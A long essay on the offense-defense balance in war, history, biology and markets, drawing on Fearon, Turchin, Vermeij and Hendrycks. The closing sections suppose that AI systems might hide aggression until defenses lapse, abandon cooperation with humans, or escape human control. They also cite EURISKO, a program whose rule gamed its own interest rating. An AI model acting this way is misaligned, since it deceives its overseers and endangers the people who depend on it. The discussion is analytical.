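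In March 1918, German infantry broke through British trenches with very few tanks. In July 1944, British armored divisions attacked near Caen after an enormous air bombardment and stalled in front of deep German defenses. Someone who judged by equipment alone would probably have expected the opposite results. Biddle praised Lieber's *War and the Engineers* for firmly denying that technology has the military and political effects theorists often attribute to it.

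Glaser and Kaufmann answer both critics by assuming that states make the best use of their forces. Under this assumption, nobody has to sort weapons into offensive and defensive classes, and a general's blunders don't change the balance. Cogan and Panda's *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, which applies the framework to Taiwan, lists force employment as one of four indicators, along with cost, territorial goals and optimality. But real armies often fall far short of the best use, which weakens Glaser and Kaufmann's answer. Fearon suggests using the doctrines states actually follow to predict their behavior, and the best possible doctrines to judge a technology.

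If Biddle is right, cheap defense depends partly on skill, so a peaceful community could own the right defensive weapons and still lose to a better-trained attacker.

### Counting wars

Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-Defense Theory*, tested statistically whether shifts in the offense-defense balance changed the number of wars and militarized disputes in the international system over time. They also compared the balance with other explanations of conflict. Their results cast doubt on offense-defense theory, while several of the other explanations had important explanatory power.

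Defenders of the theory can use Glaser and Kaufmann's definition to reply that a count for the whole system combines many pairs of states, so it could miss a strong effect between particular neighbors. Van Evera's work suggests another reply, that a measure of the actual balance would miss wars that began when leaders misjudged it. Both replies are plausible, but they make the theory harder to test, because they require estimates of pairwise balances and leaders' beliefs that don't depend on knowing which wars happened.

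Geography gives the theory better support. Fearon reports that 59 of 67 wars between states after 1815 involved neighbors, or states separated by less than 150 miles of water. Distance makes attacking harder, so we would expect this pattern if cheap defense prevents wars, but neighbors also have more to quarrel about, which could explain part of it. European states also fought more wars overseas as transport became cheaper between the sixteenth century and 1900. Fearon counts the peace between major powers since 1945 as some support too, although nuclear weapons protect states by threatening retaliation rather than by blocking an attack.

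### How strong defense can make war safer to start

Fearon found the reverse pattern when he compared conventional warfare in two periods. He avoided the problem of classifying weapons by looking at the wars themselves. He took defense to have the advantage when wars were long and had few decisive battles, and offense when they were short and decisive.

By this measure, defense was stronger in Europe between 1648 and 1789 than between 1815 and 1913. In the earlier period, an invader who went around a fortress left its supply lines exposed, while one who stopped to besiege it could lose most of a season. Napoleon's mass armies, and later better roads and railways, made quick victories possible. Fearon used data that Levy had compiled on the great powers:

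| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars with a great power on at least one side | 32 (0.22 a year) | 18 (0.18 a year) |
| Wars with great powers on both sides | 20 (0.14 a year) | 4 (0.04 a year) |
| Median length of wars involving a great power | 4 years | under 10 months |
| Average great-power battle deaths in those wars | 152,070 | 38,620 |

Great powers fought each other more than three times as often when defense was stronger. Fearon attributes this to leaders having less to lose. Between 1648 and the French Revolution, no monarch of a major power lost the throne to an enemy or a domestic revolt after a war. After Napoleon, one or two lost battles could bring an enemy army into the capital. Fearon cites a study of 1815 to 1975, which found that 29.5 percent of regimes that lost a war fell violently during it or within three years. Among regimes that had started the war they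 lost, 44 percent did.

Fearon illustrates the effect with two states that divide a region between them. Each values a share x of the region at √x, so each additional piece is worth less to it. If a war gives each state everything or nothing with equal chances, its average value is 0.5, the same as a guaranteed 25 percent of the region, so each state would prefer any larger peaceful share to fighting. If a stalemate that leaves each with half is also possible, and all three outcomes are equally likely, the average value of war rises to 0.57, the same as a guaranteed 32 percent. Both states now demand more to stay at peace, although neither has grown stronger. Fearon expects negotiations to fail more often when fewer deals satisfy both sides.

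Safety at home can also free a state to fight elsewhere. France, Britain and Russia took part in the most wars after 1815 (22 for France and 19 each for Britain and Russia). Many were colonial wars at the edges of their empires, with no risk of an enemy reaching Paris, London or St. Petersburg. Germany, which had the worst natural borders of the major powers, fought fewer than half as many wars. The Channel protected Britain's own values, but it also made it easier for Britain to conquer people without such protection.

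Van Evera replied that Fearon's logic seems sound, but that very few policymakers in history have argued for caution because offense was strong. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a king may avoid a war that could cost him his throne without mentioning the offense-defense balance. The more serious objections are that Fearon compares only two periods and that much else changed between them. The peace settlement of 1815 resolved many old disputes, and rulers increasingly had to justify their wars to the public. Fearon himself thinks that other causes of war generally matter more than military technology, except for nuclear weapons.

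His comparison may also fit the model in which Bressler and colleagues find that the worst results lie in the middle of the range. Defense in the eighteenth century may have been strong enough to prolong wars without being cheap enough to prevent them. Attacking could also save money, because an army abroad could live partly by plunder. Before his war with Spain in 1667, Louis XIV said it was more convenient to send his army into Spanish lands than to keep feeding it at his subjects' expense. Even if cheap defense makes conquest unlikely, it won't discourage aggression unless a failed attack also brings the attacker heavy losses.

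### Drones and the war in Ukraine

Four months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Hammes (2021) forecast in *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again* that new technology would favor defenders in conventional war. A defender can wait in a prepared position, watch through satellites and drones, and send out no signal until it fires, while an attacker has to move and so reveals itself. Hammes thought a defender might send hundreds or even thousands of loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, against each attacking brigade. But he allowed that an attacker with modern weapons and ideas can still dominate a defender that relies on old ones, as Azerbaijan had shown in its campaign against Armenia.

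The war in Ukraine has appeared to favor defense at some times and offense at others. Russian columns stalled outside Kyiv in early 2022 and withdrew. That autumn, Ukraine retook most of the Kharkiv region within weeks. In 2023, Ukraine's offensive in the south stalled in front of minefields and trenches, with drones overhead. In August 2024, Ukraine surprised Russia by seizing territory in the Kursk region, though it lost most of it by the following spring.

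Biddle's argument explains much of this, because attacks did well where defenders were thinly spread or surprised and failed against deep, prepared positions. Drones may also have favored defense, since both armies had far more of them in the later years, when the front mostly moved slowly. But both sides were also building deeper defenses over the same period, so it's hard to separate the two explanations.

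The cost ratio can also change within months. In a hypothetical case, a defender's drones cost 500 dollars each and one in ten destroys a supply truck worth 50,000 dollars, so the defender spends 5,000 dollars per truck destroyed. If the attacker installs jammers and only one drone in 200 destroys a truck, the defender spends 100,000 dollars per truck, twice its value. Attackers can also use drones against a defender's trucks and trenches. Cogan and Panda conclude that drones could help Taiwan by increasing an invader's losses and complicating its supply, but only if Taiwan buys them cost-effectively, can keep producing them and adapts its doctrine.

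The methods described so far can't easily settle the question during the war. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio requires an estimate of what the best possible attack would cost, which can't be inferred from the attacks that armies actually make. Fearon's method needs data from many wars, and he says it can't track the balance from year to year or even from decade to decade. Experts also still disagree about the past. Hammes holds that offense generally dominated conventional battles from the end of the First World War until recently, which is hard to reconcile with the view that defense had the advantage on the NATO front.

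Even a clear defensive advantage would not always help the victim. Jervis pointed out that when an army can build strong defenses quickly, an aggressor can use them to keep the territory it seized at the start of the war. Germany did this in France during the First World War, and Russia did it in southern Ukraine in 2023.

### Starting wars and gaining from them

Most of this research is about when wars begin. But the argument about selection depends on whether states that attack end up with more than states that don't, and the number of wars is a poor measure of that. Frederick the Great wrote that the most a prince could expect from great success was a small frontier town, or some territory that wouldn't pay the interest on the war's expenses. If he was right, the aggression common in his time was unprofitable. Its persistence for more than a century suggests that selection against it was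 weak, or that princes were fighting for something other than profit.

After 1800, aggression may have become both rarer and more rewarding. Major powers that started wars won slightly more than half of them in earlier centuries and 73.6 percent in the nineteenth. The higher win rate doesn't prove that aggression became more rewarding, because a state can lose more than it gains in a war it wins, and leaders may have become more careful about which wars to start. Testing the selection argument would require comparing how much land, population and income aggressive and peaceful states gained over several generations. Neither Fearon's comparison nor the event counts of Gortzak and colleagues do this.

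## Whether military technology has decided which societies survive

Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, and his collaborators have come closest to testing the selection argument over many generations. In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013) asked why states of millions of people formed in some parts of Africa, Europe and Asia long before they did in others.

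Their answer concerns ultrasocial traits, their term for norms and institutions that help a large society but burden its smaller parts. Examples include trust in people outside one's own ethnic group, professional bureaucracies and religions open to everyone. An ethnic group that helps strangers loses out to neighbors who help only their own, so these traits tend to disappear unless something favors them. Turchin and colleagues proposed that war favors them, because societies that hold together defeat those that don't.

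### Horses, mountains and the map of empires

The simulation divided the land into squares 100 kilometers on a side and covered 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. Each farming square began as an independent community. Squares next to the Eurasian steppe, the grassland where nomads rode horses, also began with military technologies such as chariots and cavalry, which then spread from neighbor to neighbor. Communities often lost ultrasocial traits and rarely gained them.

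A state's power in the simulation depends on its size multiplied by its average number of ultrasocial traits, and a defender gets a bonus for altitude. The chance that an attack succeeds is the attacker's power minus the defender's, divided by the sum of the two, and a weaker attacker always fails. If the attacker's power is 21 and the defender's is 6, the attack succeeds 56 percent of the time. A mountain that adds 10 to the defender's power cuts this to 14 percent, and one that adds 15 cuts it to zero.

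Military technology in the simulation raises the chance that the winner's culture replaces the loser's, whether by conversion, assimilation, expulsion or killing, but it doesn't affect the chance of winning. Horses therefore differ from a low defensive multiplier, which would make victory more likely. Altitude is the closest thing to cheap defense, since it stops attacks and helps a defeated community keep its culture.

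Turchin and colleagues compared the results with historical maps, drawn at 100-year intervals, of every state larger than about 100,000 square kilometers. They counted how often each of 2,647 farming squares lay inside such a state during each of the three millennia.

| Version of the simulation | Share of the variation it explains |
|---|---|
| Full version | 65% |
| Altitude has no effect | 48% |
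| Military technology starts in random places | 17% |
| Military technology has no effect on cultural replacement | 16% |

The 65 percent comes from favorable settings of the simulation's parameters, but a broad range of settings explained about half the variation or more.

Thomas (2014), in *If we have mis-communicated, should we call the whole thing off?*, objected that the table compares the simulation only with reduced versions of itself. He proposed an alternative in which complex societies spread from the early river civilizations along trade routes, without war. He also argued that the simulation's rules don't specify that the ultrasocial traits are social or that the conquests are military. Any asset that gave a region power would spread in the same way, and "warfare" could equally represent migration or colonization.

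Thomas also thought that altitude was a poor stand-in for defensible terrain, because a high plateau can be flat. He suspected that the altitude bonus kept simulated empires off the Central Asian plateaus for the wrong reason. Turchin and colleagues replied that simplicity was a virtue in a model and that altitude was not a strong predictor of empires. But removing altitude from the model cuts the fit from 65 to 48 percent, so Thomas's objection matters if we treat the mountains as evidence about cheap defense.

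### Tests on a database of past societies

The same group later moved from simulation to historical and archaeological data. In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) used the Seshat database's records on 373 societies in 35 regions. They tested 17 possible causes, in more than 100,000 combinations, to see which conditions in one century predicted a society's size, hierarchy and form of government in the next.

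The joint spread of iron and cavalry was the strongest predictor of all three. Productive farming also predicted them, while trade, irrigation and class conflict had no consistent effect. Cavalry makes a fairly good test because stateless people on the steppe invented mounted warfare, so large states can't have caused it. In each major region of Eurasia, very large empires appeared three or four centuries after cavalry. The largest reached about 3 million square kilometers, which remained the limit for nearly two thousand years, until gunpowder.

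Effective weapons alone were not enough for a society to control a large territory. The Aztecs had such weapons, but their troops and supplies moved on foot, and they controlled less than 30,000 square kilometers.

These results don't cleanly separate offense from defense. The study's general index of military technology includes armor and other defenses as well as weapons, because it is meant to measure how intense warfare was. Iron improved plows as well as swords. Turchin and colleagues found that societies grew after warfare became more intense, and only the cavalry result points specifically to attack.

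A group of historians also criticized the database, objecting to how much of the coding research assistants had done and to how the project filled gaps in the record. The Seshat team answered in *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born* (2018) that the historians had misunderstood or misrepresented its methods. The dispute concerned an earlier Seshat paper, which claimed that belief in moralizing gods appeared only after societies had become complex. Beheim, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argued that its treatment of missing data undermined this conclusion, and the paper was retracted in 2021.

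Iron blades and horse gear survive in the ground better than evidence of beliefs does, so missing data may be less of a problem for research on warfare. But independent checks are scarce. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of this field, found eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which use Seshat. *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues, 2020) is another test that supports the 2013 result, but it shares all four of the 2013 paper's authors.

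### Altruism at home and hostility abroad

If war rewards cooperation within a society, it may also reward hatred of outsiders. The economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles built the best-known model of this in 2007. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* describes each simulated person in the model as having two independent preferences. Altruists help their own group at a loss to themselves. Parochial people avoid peaceful dealings with other groups and provoke conflicts with them.

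Altruism or parochialism on its own leaves a person worse off, since altruists give things away and parochial people miss the gains from trade. Choi and Bowles found that the two could still spread together, because parochial people start wars, altruists fight in them, and groups with many people who are both tend to win and replace the losers.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose altruists leave 5 percent fewer children than selfish members of their own group, and two groups of equal size are 70 and 30 percent altruist. After a generation of peace, the altruists' overall share falls from 50 percent to 49. If the more altruistic group then conquers the other and replaces its population, the share rises to 69 percent. It would then take about fifteen generations of peace for the share to fall back to 50.

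If attacks on outsiders always fail, parochial people gain nothing from their hostility and still lose the trade, so hostility should decline. But altruism in this model also depends on conquest. *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation* explains that in models of this kind, traits that favor the group need competition between groups to evolve. If conquests stopped, the share of altruists in the example would fall from 50 percent to 10 percent in about 43 generations.

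How much altruism survives might depend on why the attacks fail. If a village holds out because its people risk their lives taking turns on the wall, a village of shirkers will fall, and war still favors altruism. If the wall holds with almost nobody on it, war favors neither altruism nor hostility. Cooperation would then need another basis, such as the repeated dealings and punishment of cheats that Millidge relies on. Outside the model, the evidence that altruism and hostility occur together is mixed in both small-scale and industrialized societies, according to *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism*.

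So the link between strong offense and bad values is not simple. The traits that war rewards in the 2013 simulation include trust in strangers, which most people consider good. Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, reports that, in a later Seshat analysis, warfare also played a major role in the rise of moralizing religions. Larger societies don't seem to have fought much more cruelly either. Basava (2025) compared 73 societies in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*.

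Still, these traits spread in the simulation because conquered people lost their own culture and sometimes their lives. Selection of this kind favors kindness to fellow citizens, but not necessarily to anyone else.

### Castles, cannon and the bastioned fortress

In western Europe, the advantage shifted from defense to offense and back within a few centuries. After the Carolingian empire broke up in the ninth century, local lords built castles, at first mostly of earth and timber and later of stone. A few men could hold one against an army. In 1403 and 1404, a garrison of about thirty held Caernarfon against Owain Glyndŵr's Welsh rebels and their French allies.

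A king could usually take a single castle if he was willing to spend months on it, as Philip II of France did at Château Gaillard in 1203 and 1204. He could not do that to every disobedient vassal, so many lords kept their own courts, tolls and soldiers, and fought private wars with each other. Cheap defense kept many different kinds of rulers in power, including brutal ones whose peasants had little hope that anyone would remove them.

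Siege guns made castle walls less reliable protection in the fifteenth century. When Charles VII of France retook Normandy in 1449 and 1450, his forces captured some sixty fortified places in little more than a year, and many surrendered once the guns arrived. A siege train needed foundries, powder, trained gunners and hundreds of draft animals, which few besides kings and the richest princes could pay for. Lords who could no longer rely on their walls had to obey or bargain. But Charles already had a permanent tax and a standing army before the campaign, so the guns may have strengthened a state that was growing anyway.

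Italian engineers responded with low, thick walls backed with earth, which absorbed cannonballs, and angled bastions from which the defenders' guns could cover every stretch of wall. These fortresses spread across Europe in the sixteenth century, and sieges became long again. Ostend held out against the Spanish army for more than three years, from 1601 to 1604.

The return of strong defense didn't bring back the independent lords. A bastioned fortress with its guns and garrison cost far more than a lord could afford, and kings were tearing down the old castles. In 1626 the French crown ordered the demolition of fortifications away from the frontiers. Small states struggled too. According to the historian Geoffrey Parker, Siena spent so much on new fortifications in the 1550s that it had too little left for an army, and it lost its independence. The Dutch Republic was also small, but it was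 rich, and its fortified towns helped it keep Spain out until Spain recognized its independence in 1648.

The defensive multiplier in the village example leaves out the minimum resources needed for an adequate defense. If an adequate wall uses 40 tonnes of grain whatever the size of the store, it may be worth building for a village with 200 tonnes, but a village with 30 cannot build it. Defense can therefore take far fewer resources than attack and still favor large societies. Castles required few enough resources to protect individual lords, while bastioned fortresses required so many that they protected states instead.

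Places without such fortresses had no protection from the guns. At least four chiefdoms ruled the Hawaiian Islands before Captain Cook's expedition arrived in 1778. One of their rulers, Kamehameha I, obtained Western weapons soon afterward and, as Turchin and colleagues recount, used them to unify the archipelago.

### The decline of conquest

Nearly half of the states on the world map in 1816 no longer exist, as the political scientist Tanisha Fazal notes at the start of *State Death*. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, argues that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially vulnerable. Each rival feared that the other would take the buffer first, and neither could credibly promise to leave it alone. *Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine* gives Poland, Korea in 1905 and Estonia in 1940 as examples. This kind of selection removes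 states because of their location, whatever their strategy or values.

Violent state deaths nearly stopped after 1945. The exceptions include Iraq and Afghanistan, whose governments the United States overthrew, though it left their borders in place, as *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) points out. But *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), by the political scientist Dan Altman, showed that attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognized. Altman has since gathered data on 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024 for a book, *Taking Territory*. The Dickey Center's notice about the book, *Dan Altman* (2026), describes the usual modern method as seizing a small area and then trying to avoid a war over it.

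Scholars disagree about why the larger conquests stopped. Fazal credits a norm against conquest, which the United States promoted and the United Nations Charter wrote into law. Azar Gat, a political scientist interviewed in Bower's *Scientists battle over whether violence has declined over time*, argues that peaceful economic competition among industrialized nations made war rarer and less deadly. Nuclear weapons may have deterred attacks on the states that own them and on their allies, though Britain's did not stop Argentina from seizing the Falkland Islands in 1982.

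Occupation may also have become too expensive. A population with rifles and a strong national identity can make a conquered country cost more than it yields, as the Soviet Union found in Afghanistan. The political scientist Peter Liberman has argued, however, that ruthless occupiers could still profit from industrial economies, as Germany did in western Europe during the Second World War.

These explanations predict different patterns. If occupation is the obstacle, whole countries should be safe while small, thinly populated areas remain tempting, which resembles what Altman found. But Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that the land's material value explains few of these seizures. In their account, actors often take territory to be seen taking it, and their motives often have to do with military careers.

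A norm against conquest should protect sovereign states everywhere. Lemke tested this in the developing world in *How States Die* (2025), and also counted "territorial contenders", which control land without diplomatic recognition. His chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) reports that state death there became less likely after 1945 only for the contenders, which the norm was never meant to cover. If so, the decline among recognized states happened mostly in the developed world, and trade or nuclear alliances would explain that better than a universal norm.

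Only one of the four explanations, costly occupation, is a form of cheap defense, so the decline of conquest is weak evidence that cheap defense ends aggression. The decline may also not last. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) describes Russia's attempt to capture all of Ukraine as an outlier, but warns that other powers may be more tempted to try conquest if Russia keeps part of the country.

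Lemke's other findings raise doubts about how strongly war has selected among states in modern times. Stronger states were no less likely to die, and states that won conflicts did not last longer. But in the 2013 simulation, conquest is the only way to grow, and large, cohesive states win. Both results can be right because they cover different centuries, and because Lemke measures how long states last while Turchin and colleagues measure where large states were located. A state can repeatedly gain territory and people without outlasting its neighbors.

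## Predators, prey and what escalation between them shows

Fossils record how animal attackers have fared against improving defenses for more than 500 million years, while written history covers only a few thousand years of war. The biologist Geerat Vermeij calls the pattern he sees in the fossil record escalation. In *Evolution and Escalation* (1987), he describes how species adapt to their enemies, or live within the limits those enemies set, as the enemies get better at acquiring and keeping resources. These enemies include predators, competitors, parasites and prey that fight back.

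Escalation differs from strict coevolution. The Molecular Ecologist's *Don’t ask “When is it coevolution?” — ask “How is it coevolution?”* (2023) quotes the usual definition of coevolution, which the biologist Daniel Janzen gave in 1980. Under that definition, a trait in one population changes in response to a trait in a second, and the second population then changes in response to the first. Escalation needs only the first step. For example, snails may evolve thicker shells because crabs crush thin ones, while crabs evolve stronger claws because they fight other crabs. In that case, thicker shells don't lead to stronger claws, so snails can become better defended without setting off an arms race.

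### Armor, drill holes and scars

*A bottom-up perspective on ecosystem change in Mesozoic oceans* describes how Vermeij first observed that living crabs in the tropical Indo-Pacific have stronger claws than crabs in the western Atlantic, and that the snails alongside them have thicker shells. Fossils show a similar difference over time. Loosely coiled shells with wide openings were common before the Jurassic, but snails with tight coils, narrow openings and spines increasingly replaced them afterward. More food at the bottom of the food chain may also have supported more predators, so better weapons may not be the whole explanation.

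Some predators drill through shells, leaving holes that paleontologists can count as successful attacks. *Adaptive responses in Cambrian predator and prey* (2025) examined small armor plates from an animal that lived about 517 million years ago in what is now South Australia. More than 200 plates had holes, and plates became thicker as holes became more common. According to ScienceAlert, the share of plates with holes peaked at almost 4 percent and fell to about 2 percent after the armor thickened again. If the thicker armor caused the drop, it roughly halved the predator's success without ending the attacks.

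Healed scars on snail shells are hard to interpret because they record failed attacks, which can become more common when defense improves or when attacks increase. Suppose crabs attack 100 snails and 20 survive with scars. The number of scarred snails doubles if thicker shells let 40 survive, but it also doubles if the crabs attack 200 snails with the same success rate.

The trends also vary among animal groups. *Bite marks and predation of fossil jawless fish* reports that bite marks on armored jawless fish became more common between the middle Silurian and the late Devonian. *Abundance Is Not Enough* found scars on 112 of 538 fossil bivalves, but no clear change over time. *An asynchronous Mesozoic marine revolution* (Petsios, Portell and colleagues, 2021) found that predators began drilling sea urchins and their relatives much more often only in the Eocene, long after attacks on mollusks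 had increased. It found no matching improvement in the sea urchins' defenses. Older rocks tend to preserve less, which can make a steady rate of attack look like a rising one.

These mixed results fit Vermeij's general idea better than they fit a single worldwide race. Bambach reviewed Vermeij's 1987 book in *A Master Naturalist's Manifesto* and called it an "unreconstructed" manifesto for explaining life through adaptation and natural selection.

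Predators can also respond to armor by choosing different prey. *Deciphering deterministic factors of predation pressures in deep time* (Ishikawa, Kase and Tsutsui, 2018) used drill holes in 9,139 fossil snails to estimate separately how often predators attacked each kind of snail and how easily the attacks succeeded. The results suggest that drilling predators avoided prey that gave too little food for the work of drilling.

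Whether weak prey can support a predator depends on how easily the predator finds them. Suppose a snail gives a crab 10 units of energy. Opening a thin shell uses 4 units, opening a thick one uses 12, and testing each snail uses 1. If one snail in five has a thin shell, the crab tests five on average and gains 1 unit per meal. If only one in ten does, the crab loses 4 units per meal and eventually starves, so the thick-shelled snails protect the thin-shelled ones. But if testing a snail takes a tenth of the energy, the crab gains 5 units per meal even when only one snail in ten has a thin shell. Strong defenses among most villages would protect a poorly defended one in the same way, unless raiders could easily identify it.

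### Running for life or for dinner

Dawkins and Krebs gave a reason to expect prey to improve faster than predators in *Arms races between and within species* (1979). They called it the life-dinner principle, after a fable of Aesop's in which the rabbit runs for its life and the fox only for its dinner. A fox that loses nine chases out of ten can still raise cubs, but a rabbit that loses one chase has no more young. Selection therefore favors faster rabbits more strongly than faster foxes. According to the blog Evilutionary Biologist (2008), they also suggested that such races can lead to extinction.

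The life-dinner principle, which favors defenders over time, doesn't hold everywhere. Frozen Evolution's *Life-dinner principle* notes that parasites reverse it, because a parasite that fails to overcome its host usually dies, while a host that fails to resist usually just has fewer offspring. Rarity can also help the attacker. Every cuckoo descends from cuckoos that got other birds to raise their chicks, but many birds of the host species never meet a cuckoo, so selection on them to resist is weak. *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, by McLean, Herberstein and Kokko, describes a tug of war between this rare-enemy principle and the life-dinner principle.

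The rare-enemy principle is a reason to doubt that cheap defense would gradually remove aggressors. As attackers become rare, defenders gain less from keeping up their defenses, so any remaining attackers may find them easier to beat.

### Newts and garter snakes

Newts of the genus *Taricha*, in western North America, carry tetrodotoxin in their skin. This poison kills many kinds of predator by blocking the sodium channels that nerves and muscles use to send signals. Some newts carry 14 milligrams, enough to kill ten to twenty people. Some common garter snakes have altered sodium channels and can swallow the newts whole, but these snakes crawl more slowly than nonresistant ones.

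Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008), in *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, looked for places where one side had won the arms race between newts and snakes. They measured the poison in 383 newts from 28 places between British Columbia and southern California, then compared it with earlier tests of how much an injection of the poison slowed 2,449 snakes from the same places.

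Researchers called a place mismatched if even the most poisonous local newt would leave an average snake with more than 85 percent of its normal speed, or if every newt would leave it with less than 15 percent. In such places, differences in how poisonous the newts are don't affect which newts or snakes survive an encounter. If snakes slow down only at 50 milligrams, a newt with 3 milligrams gets eaten just like a newt with 1, so selection by the snakes can't favor more poison.

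| What Hanifin and colleagues found | Places | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Poison and resistance close enough for the race to continue | 18 | 64% |
| Snakes unharmed, but newts have little or no poison, so the race seems never to have started | 6 | 21% |
| Snakes unharmed although newts are moderately or highly poisonous, so the snakes seem to have escaped the race | 4 | 14% |
| Newts too poisonous for any local snake | 0 | 0% |

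The snakes were ahead in more than a third of the places, but they seem to have escaped an actual race in only four, or one in seven. The snakes in those four places belong to two related groups, so the escape may have happened only once or twice. *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution*, a later study, also found that newts carry more poison where snakes are more resistant.

Hanifin and colleagues noted that their results appear to contradict the life-dinner principle. One possible reason is that the newts are dangerous prey, so a snake that picks the wrong one risks its life as well as its dinner. Another is that a small genetic change can greatly increase resistance. At Willow Creek in California, the snakes' extreme resistance comes from a change in a single amino acid. The newts there don't seem to have reached a physical limit on how poisonous they can be, since newts in Benton,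 Oregon, are far more poisonous.

The poison can still protect newts from other predators where it no longer affects snakes. A defense that works against most attackers can therefore fail completely against one specialist, which then faces less competition for the prey. The specialist's advantage may not last, because resistant snakes crawl more slowly and could lose resistance once they have more than they need. But Hanifin and colleagues found no mismatched places with intermediate levels of poison and resistance, which they would expect to see if resistance were declining in snake populations that the poison no longer affects.

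Predation has continued even though better defense has pushed predators toward weaker prey and burdened both sides, and one side has sometimes escaped a particular contest. This is partly because most predators have no other way to live. In the village model, raiders could return to farming when raids became worthless, but a snake has no such alternative, so it keeps hunting as long as some prey are worth the effort.

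### Teeth and armor, or trade

Trade gives human attackers another option that snakes lack. In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler (1988) compared natural ecosystems and markets as models for systems of competing computer programs. In nature, they argued, the stable strategy is "teeth and armor", where teeth include a cheetah's legs and armor includes a skunk's scent. Even plants that never attack each other waste resources by growing tall trunks to reach the light first. If plants could cooperate, they could cover the ground with grass or moss and store the saved energy as sugar or starch.

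In the idealized market they describe, nobody can take property without the owner's consent, so an actor that wants something has to offer something in return. They expected the stable strategy to be "productive and wary". Producers gain by offering useful goods, and buyers need to be wary because fraud is still possible.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. Two cooperators earned 3 points each per move, two cheats earned 1 each, and a cheat earned 5 against a cooperator, which got nothing. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperated first and then copied its opponent's previous move. Over 200 moves, two Tit for Tat programs earn 600 points each. A program that always cheats earns 204 against Tit for Tat and 200 against another cheat. In a population of cheats that meet at random, Tit for Tat does better than cheating once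 it makes up more than about 0.25 percent of the population. Retaliation works as a cheap defense because it limits the loss from a cheat to a single move.

Programs can also gain an advantage without force. EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, contained rules of thumb that competed for processing time according to how interesting the system rated them. One rule earned the highest possible rating by listing itself as a creator of other highly rated rules. Miller and Drexler proposed making rules pay for processing with money they couldn't create, so that a group of rules that only rewarded each other would go broke. They acknowledged that their market would still have problems with fraud, monopoly and public goods.

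### Comparing AI systems with animals and traders

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks expects AI systems to be more like the animals. He argues that races between weapons and defenses cause suffering and waste resources, often without leaving species better off than their ancestors, and that similar races could lock AI systems in permanent conflict.

Secure property is the main reason to expect something better. Miller and Drexler proposed to secure it by encapsulation, where a program can reach another program's data only by sending a request that the other program handles itself. The system's rules would then make theft impossible. But real software has flaws that attackers can exploit, and whoever controls the computer can rewrite the rules or turn it off. A thief or an army could also seize the computer, so encapsulation doesn't remove the need for defenses outside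 the machine.

AI systems would probably trade with each other if they can do different things and keep track of reputations. It is less clear whether they would keep trading with people. Hendrycks argues that they would gain little from it once they were far more capable, just as people rarely cooperate with ravens. Economists would reply that a weaker partner can still earn something if the stronger one's time is limited, but that limit matters less if AI systems are easy to copy. Suppose a copy uses 1 unit of energy a day and does ten tasks. If anyone can make more copies, competition drives the price of a task toward 0.1 units. A person who does two tasks a day then earns 0.2 units, which may be too little to live on.

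People who own land or machines could still live on the income from them if their property is secure. *Comparative Ecology* assumes that nobody gets hurt when a market participant goes broke, because the participants are not people. This assumption fails if people or conscious AI systems take part. Those with nothing to sell can be ruined even if the market prevents all theft.

Copying affects defense too. A newt can't give its poison to newts in the next valley, but a programmer who fixes a flaw can send the repair to every copy of a program. Identical copies also share any undiscovered flaw, so one attack may work on all of them. Hendrycks notes that farmers plant different varieties of seed so that a single disease can't destroy the whole field. Backups weaken the life-dinner principle, because an AI system can restore a lost copy, though a person it attacks has no backup.

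Natural selection rarely favors a change that makes an animal worse off now, even if it would help many generations later. AI systems with foresight can accept a loss now for a later gain, as investors do when they fund a project that loses money for years. Actors with foresight can also see that an arms race is wasteful and agree to limit it, or form a coalition against an aggressor. Hendrycks proposes such a coalition of AI systems and people, but warns that it fails if one system is stronger than all the others combined.

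But foresight doesn't guarantee restraint. In one of Hendrycks's examples, a country's leaders expect to lose a war unless they let AI systems control more of their weapons, which they think carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of the systems. They may accept the risk even though both countries would be safer if neither took it. Aggressors can also use foresight to hide. Hendrycks cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that people with predatory tendencies usually hold back when they expect punishment, so punishment hasn't removed those tendencies. An AI system that attacked only when defenses lapsed would lose little from cheap defense the rest of the time.

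According to Hendrycks, AI systems might adapt as much in hours as biological evolution does in hundreds of thousands of years. If attackers and defenders both adapted a thousand times faster, neither would necessarily gain an advantage. The advantage would go to the side that needed the smaller change, as seems to have happened with the snakes at Willow Creek, or to the side that adapted faster. People on their own would be the slower side, since raising and educating each generation takes about twenty years. They could use AI systems to defend themselves, but their safety would then depend on those systems staying loyal to them.

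## Conquest, destruction and coercion have different costs

A garter snake gains from a newt only by eating it, but human attackers can profit without capturing anything. For example, a walled village might hand over grain to attackers who threaten to poison its well.

Calling this village "defense-dominant" because of its wall conflates three questions whose answers vary with the target: whether attackers can take and use what the village has, whether they can destroy it, and whether they can profit by threatening to destroy it.

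| Target | Can an attacker take and use it? | Can an attacker ruin it? | Can an attacker profit from a threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortified land | Not easily while the walls hold | Often, since fields and wells tend to lie outside the walls | Sometimes, as when towns paid raiders to leave |
| A nuclear-armed state | Almost never, because it can retaliate | Yes, if the attacker also has nuclear weapons | Seldom |
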